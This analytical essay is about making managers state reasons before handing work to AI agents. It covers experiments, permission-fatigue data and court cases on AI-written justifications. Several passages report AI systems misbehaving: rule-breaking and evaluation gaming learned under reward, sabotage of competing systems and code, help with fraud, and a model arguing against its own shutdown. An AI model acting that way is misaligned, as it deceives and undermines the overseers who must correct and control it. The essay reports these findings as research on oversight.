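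That sentence states a policy without explaining it, so this is only loosely a test of reasons. More surprisingly, when de la Fuente and Conmy replaced it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems," the model boxed 62.5% of its answers. This irrelevant sentence produced about 60% of the improvement, and they don't know why. Other irrelevant sentences helped less, and one raised the figure only to 21.5%. The content of the sentence did matter, but comparing only the first two versions would have exaggerated its effect.

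The most direct comparison of explained and unexplained rules found little difference. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small model on three versions of a constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. All three contained the same five rules, including being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One version gave no reasons. Another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The last derived most of the rules from loyalty to America. For example, it explained that the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

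The three models performed about equally well on tests of misbehaviour and ability. Khursheed and colleagues then trained them further with rewards for breaking some of the rules. All three learned to break them, and were about equally likely to argue that a rule didn't apply to the case at hand. The researchers trained only one model on each version, so they could have missed a modest difference.

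This result may differ from Anthropic's because the two projects used different kinds of reasons. An argument that works through a particular dilemma shows how a principle applies to it. The claim that honesty serves American interests gives a motive for being honest but doesn't help decide what honesty requires. If that explains the difference, a manager should expect "we must be able to restore any customer's data within a day" to help an agent more than "data is vital to our business". But the models also differed in size and training, so the kind of reason may not have mattered.

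*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an older experiment that supports the value of detail. Researchers trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is "good for humanity", and it recognised harm better than a model trained on people's ratings of answers. But more specific principles gave the researchers better control over the behaviour those principles covered.

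*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says that rules are predictable but can produce bad results in situations nobody anticipated, whereas judgement can adapt. The passage explains why Anthropic gives its models reasons, but it is not evidence that a user's reasons improve an agent's work.

### Agents that ask what the user wants

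If a manager forgets to state the purpose of a task, an agent can make up for it by asking a good question, but agents differ widely in how often they ask. In Ji and colleagues' tests, one combination of model and software asked for clarification in 44.5% of runs and another in 1.7%. The software mattered as well as the model, since the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own software and in 10.5% with another program.

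The agents asked questions more often when the object of a request was less clear, but they didn't consistently do so when the intended action was less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object leads to an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means. When the whole request is vague, it's less clear what to ask. A manager therefore can't assume that an agent will ask about the purpose when it needs to know.

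Researchers are trying to improve how agents decide when to ask questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions, while an earlier method that looks for disagreements between draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask when it should. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague or clear.

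*Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 incomplete software requests, warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's working material with irrelevant answers. The agent can instead state its assumption and continue, which is one of the responses that *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) looks for in research agents. This works well for a report, which the user can send back, but badly for a deletion, which may be impossible to undo.

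*SWE-Clar* (2026) uses a method that would also suit research on telling agents the purpose of a task. A coding agent can question a simulated client before writing any software. The researchers then score the agent's answers to questions about what the client needs separately from whether the software works. The two scores would distinguish an agent that understood the client but programmed badly from one that guessed right. Shattuck could make that distinction only by examining how the officers had reasoned.

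### Purposes that conflict with limits

Telling a subordinate the purpose of an order also gives them grounds for departing from it, which the Prussian army wanted. In a story that Stewart repeats, an officer excused a tactical error by saying he had followed orders. A prince replied that the king had made the officer a major because he would know when not to obey.

Few companies would want an AI agent to take that attitude to a rule against deleting backups. If the manager tells the agent only the rule, the agent has no argument for breaking it. If the manager also tells it that the company needs to save money before the end of the month, the agent might conclude that the manager would make an exception.

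The scenarios in *Teaching Claude Why* show that something like this can happen. In them, the AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They don't show how much of the misbehaviour came from stating the goal, because that would require a comparison with the same scenarios without a stated goal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes more recent models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as agents.

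Training experiments also suggest that reasons can strengthen bad behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to value its own continued operation, and its arguments against being shut down were most forceful when the training examples explicitly stated why its operation mattered. The comparison examples also included some practical reasons, so this shows the effect of more explicit reasons rather than of giving reasons instead of none.

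Sharing a purpose doesn't guarantee agreement about what to do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* studied AI advisors that could share a person's values and still recommend the opposite choice. For someone who puts family first, one advisor might recommend turning down a promotion to spend time with the children, while another recommends taking it because the money will support them. The study found that when people were only choosing whom to ask, they most often picked an advisor that shared their values but disagreed with their decision. They were more cautious about handing over control, rejecting all the advisors in 38% of choices about which one could act for them, compared with 12% of choices about which one to consult.

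A false purpose could be worse than none. If a manager writes, without checking, that nobody needs the old files, the agent has less reason to look for contracts among them. A vague purpose, such as "efficiency" typed into a required "Reason" box, can justify almost any method.

The Modern War Institute warns against orders with two competing priorities, such as taking the hill without losing any soldiers, and recommends ranking them. The same approach would let a manager state a purpose without weakening a limit. For example, the instruction "Lower the bill so that we stop paying for files nobody needs, but never delete a backup, even if you miss the target" puts the limit first. The die-roll experiments give some support for stating the limit explicitly, since a direct ban on misreporting was the most effective safeguard. They didn't test whether a ban still works when the instruction also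 gives the agent a good reason to ignore it.

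## A reason requirement for AI agents, worked through

Suppose the company with the cloud-storage bill requires its managers to state their reasons before an AI agent starts work. A short form could cover the purpose of the task, its limits, the choice of an agent, and the signs of a mistake. The table gives invented answers for each item.

| Question | Boilerplate answer | Specific answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
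| Why do you want this done? | To reduce costs | We pay $4,000 a month for storage. About a quarter of that is for old test results, which nobody needs once a product is on sale. |
| What must not be lost, even if the agent misses its target? | Important data | Backups, contracts, and the archive that a court has ordered us to keep |
| Why use an agent instead of an engineer or an automatic expiry date? | It is faster and more efficient | An expiry date would also delete old contracts. An engineer would need two days to search 300 folders. The agent can list the files in an hour, and I will check 50 of them before it deletes anything. |
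| What result would show that this was a mistake? | If it doesn't work | The agent lists more than 15,000 files, the bill falls by less than $500 a month, or someone asks for a deleted file. |

To write the specific answers, the manager has to find out roughly how many files there are and what else is in the folders. An engineer who reads the answers can object that some contracts are stored among the test results. The manager can also copy the purpose and the limits into the agent's instructions, which may help the agent deal with files that nobody mentioned.

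### When to ask, who reads the answers and how to word the questions

The manager should fill in the form when proposing the work, before choosing who will do it, because Tetlock's students read the evidence more carefully only if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify a verdict. Nobody needs to approve the answers, since the antibiotic prompt changed what doctors did without anyone's approval. If the manager leaves the form blank, the task's record should say that the manager gave no reason, as the patient's record did in that trial.

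The reader should be one of the engineers who would have to recover the files after an accident, because accountability seems to work best when the reader knows the subject and has a legitimate reason to ask. The manager shouldn't know which engineer it will be, since people considered more sides of an issue when they couldn't guess their listener's views. The engineers must also keep reading the reasons, which some of the New York police supervisors failed to do.

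The form includes two alternatives to an agent because the Canadian departments, when they didn't have to name any, described only carrying on as before. People filling it in also state what must not be lost, because an explicit ban on misreporting was the most effective safeguard in the die-roll experiments. They list signs of a mistake because forecasters judged partly on results were more accurate than those judged only on their process. Nobody has tested these choices together, so the complete form could work better or worse than the separate findings suggest.

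### When the form is worth the time

Requiring the form pays off if

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × d × V

Here p is the chance that a delegation is mistaken, r is the share of mistakes the form prevents, and L is the average loss from a mistake. The left side is the loss the form prevents per delegation. On the right, c is the cost of writing the answers, d is the share of good delegations managers drop because of the form, and V is the value of a good delegation.

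As an invented example, suppose 4% of delegations are mistaken and the form prevents a quarter of those mistakes. Filling it in takes three minutes of a manager's time, which costs $3, and the requirement leads managers to drop 2% of good delegations, each worth $20. If the average mistake costs L, the form saves 0.04 × 0.25 × L, or 0.01 × L, per delegation. It costs 3 + 0.96 × 0.02 × 20, or about $3.38. The form is therefore worth requiring if the average mistake costs more than about $338.

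| Assumptions | Average loss must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| As above | $338 |
| The form averts 5% of mistakes instead of 25% | $1,692 |
| Only 1% of delegations are mistaken | $1,358 |
| Managers drop half of all good delegations | $1,260 |

The answer depends heavily on r, which is also the hardest number to estimate. The best guide is an experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students in a data science course drafted a short research proposal, and a language model suggested eight revisions, four of them deliberately bad. For example, one cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another misinterpreted the possible results. Students chose which revisions the model should make. The researchers randomly assigned some students to write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, while the others only had to choose.

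Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the formula's terms, writing reasons prevented about 37% of the mistakes, with no sign that it made students reject good suggestions. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took a median of about five minutes to make all eight decisions, compared with about two minutes for those who didn't.

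This experiment is closer to a manager's decision than most of the earlier ones, because students were deciding what to let an AI do. But half the suggestions were flawed, so students had many flaws to find. A manager who makes one mistaken delegation in 25 has less reason to be suspicious, so r is probably lower at work. The experiment also didn't include a group that had to wait without writing, so the extra time may have helped more than the reasons did.

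The reasons were often poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected all of them with the same words, "Not really necessary". As with the doctors, behaviour improved even though a reader would learn very little from many of the reasons. The responses were anonymous, so worry about reputation probably mattered less here, although the students knew a class discussion would follow.

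### Which delegations to cover

An average loss can hide big differences between tasks. Suppose managers make 1,000 delegations a month. A mistake would cost $50 in 950 of them and $20,000 in the other 50. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the company gains about $7,100 a month if it requires the form for every delegation. It gains about $9,800 if it requires the form only for the 50 risky ones, because managers no longer spend $3 on each low-risk delegation to prevent an expected loss of 50 cents.

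That comparison assumes managers fill in the thousandth form as carefully as the first. If filling in so many forms reduced r from 0.25 to 0.07, the company would lose about $450 a month by requiring the form for everything.

There are no comparable data on how people tire of writing reasons, but there are data on how they tire of approving an agent's requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users gradually pay less attention to what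 they approve.

A test with 1,053 paid professionals gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That fall of around 70% is about the same as the example's drop from 0.25 to 0.07.

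An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful, but many of them avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

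Users are much more critical of plans than of single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This contrast suggests asking for a reason once for the whole task and leaving most individual commands to an automated check, although plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A sensible rule for the storage company would require the form before an agent can permanently delete anything, send data outside the company or change a system that customers use. Listing old files wouldn't need a form. One form could cover every run of a routine monthly clean-up until its scope changed.

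The software should apply the rule based on what the agent can do, regardless of how the manager describes the task. New York officers could avoid a stop report by classifying the encounter at a lower level, and a manager could avoid the rule by calling a deletion "tidying". The company should also count related tasks together, or managers may split a large deletion into small ones, just as some contracts stayed under the $20 million threshold.

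### When a language model writes the reasons

A manager can paste the questions into a chatbot and get fluent answers in seconds. If the chatbot can see the company's files, the answers may also be specific. A rule against boilerplate therefore no longer guarantees that the manager has thought about the questions.

American agencies are already experimenting with using AI to write regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee recalled the presenter describing most of a regulation's preamble as "word salad". The preamble is where an agency explains its decision, so the presenter was proposing to have Gemini write the agency's reasons.

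Gemini then produced a document that looked like a proposed regulation but, according to one employee, seemed to lack the regulation's text. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". Another employee said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

Other agencies mostly seem to use AI for a narrower job, managing public comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* summarises a press report that several are using or testing it for this. Former officials warned that courts might overturn the resulting decisions.

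Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that officials with a duty to give reasons must not hand the writing to anyone else. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," she writes in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. She thinks even editing a model's draft would breach the duty, because a busy official will tend to accept the draft's framing of the problem. Her *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025) concludes that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Another essay on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argues that writing a defence of a policy can change the minds of officials who have already chosen it, and that an AI's first draft may remove that opportunity.

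These are arguments about how writing works, and neither essay tests them on officials. Education provides some suggestive evidence. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), which describes an oral exam system at New York University's business school, reports that many students questioned in class couldn't explain a single decision in work they had submitted. This doesn't measure how much thinking chatbots replaced, because some students couldn't have explained their work before chatbots existed either. It does show that a finished text is poor evidence that its author understands it.

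Reading a model's reasons may also discourage people from using what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect. A manager might know that contracts are mixed in with the test results but not think to add this to a draft that already looks complete.

In that study, the researchers told a model to present its reasons as if it were still working out the answer, not explaining a decision already made. Anyone could give a chatbot the same instruction, so a text that reads like careful thought before a decision may come from a chatbot that a manager consulted afterwards.

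The writer can still be criticised if somebody checks the text. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in August on new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The department required programmes to teach "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how a healthy body works. The plaintiffs couldn't find five of seven articles as the department's notices cited them. Two appeared to be invented, and three had titles like those of articles in other journals.

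The judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but this is an inference, and the opinion doesn't establish that anyone used AI. The references were only one of several problems. The judge temporarily blocked the policy as probably arbitrary, partly because its terms were vague and the department hadn't explained why it was abandoning its earlier approach. The government's lawyer described the conditions as less strict than they looked, but the judge refused to rely on that description because it hadn't come from the department.

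So the duty to give reasons still exposed the department, but only after it had published them, and because its opponents had a strong motive to look up every reference. An internal form has no plaintiffs to check it, and a supervisor who skims it will probably not realise that a chatbot wrote it. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* cites a study in which untrained readers did no better than chance at identifying text by GPT-3, a much older model. Brief training raised their accuracy to only about 55%.

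A model-written rationale therefore probably removes most of the thinking, and it also removes much of the exposure unless a reader checks the claims. It saves effort, but for risky tasks the loss outweighs the saving. Suppose a chatbot cuts the writing cost from $3 to 50 cents and reduces r from 0.25 to 0.05. If a mistake would cost $20,000, the manager saves $2.50 while the company loses $160 of expected protection.

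Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, takes a more permissive view in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Ascher would let officials use models to draft text or argue against a proposal if people have enough time to review the output properly, but not where checking the work would take officials as much effort as doing it themselves.

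This suggests that the chatbot is better used to raise objections after the manager has written the reasons. Ascher also thinks reviewers should see the prompts behind a text. A prompt such as "write a convincing case for using an agent" would be very informative, though a company can't be sure of seeing what a manager types into a private account.

### Checking that the manager has thought about it

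*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes auditing a random sample of officials' responses to AI recommendations. The audits would look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, or who never reject one. Speed is the more useful sign, because an official who never overrules an AI may just be using a good one. But a manager could defeat a speed check by leaving the form open for five minutes.

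Auditors of the storage forms would do better to compare the answers with what happened. If the manager wrote that more than 15,000 files would be a bad sign and then let the agent delete 40,000, the manager either didn't know what was on the form or ignored it, whether or not a chatbot chose the number. If an engineer spends ten minutes checking one form in ten, also at $60 an hour, the audits add $1 to the cost of each form. The average loss then has to exceed about $438 instead of $338, a modest increase if the audits keep r from falling sharply.

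A conversation is harder for the manager to evade. The engineer could ask which folders the manager looked in, or what the manager would do if the agent found a contract. Managers who had used a chatbot would at least have to understand its answers. Expecting such a conversation might also make them think beforehand. Schillemans's legal professionals remembered more of the evidence when they thought they might face one.

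The New York system, called Viva, partly automates this kind of conversation. A voice AI questions each student about their work, and then three language models grade the transcript, read each other's assessments and revise their own. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) proposes a version in which the student uploads work and the model asks one question after another about it. But people who can type their answers in private can get those from a chatbot too. For 50 risky delegations a month, a two-minute conversation with a colleague about each would be simpler.

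A conversation tests whether managers understand the reasons, not whether those reasons led to the decision. A well-prepared manager could defend an agent chosen for convenience. But the engineer might still notice that nobody had thought about the contracts.

Shorter forms reduce the temptation to use a chatbot to fill them in. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who reportedly require 50 to 75 words to justify each decision about an AI's output. At that length, explaining eight decisions would take at least 400 words, more than the average student proposal in their experiment. People have little reason to outsource an answer as short as "15,000 files", and a reader can check it in seconds. But a short answer can still be empty. Cutting the number of forms would probably do more to prevent fatigue than cutting their length.

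The agent could also ask the questions itself after looking at the files. "There are 212 contracts in these folders. Should I leave them alone?" is much harder to answer with boilerplate than "What must not be lost?" The blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code already pauses for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. That finding doesn't show whether the questions are good, and frequent questions could become as tiresome as permission requests.

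It would make sense for the agent to ask two or three questions with its plan, before it has permission to delete anything. It shouldn't suggest answers, because managers could then accept them with a click. The chatbot in the experiment on the four-day working week withheld its drafting help from some writers until they had stated a position. An agent could similarly wait for the manager's own answers before preparing the record, and store them word for word for the engineer who reads them later.
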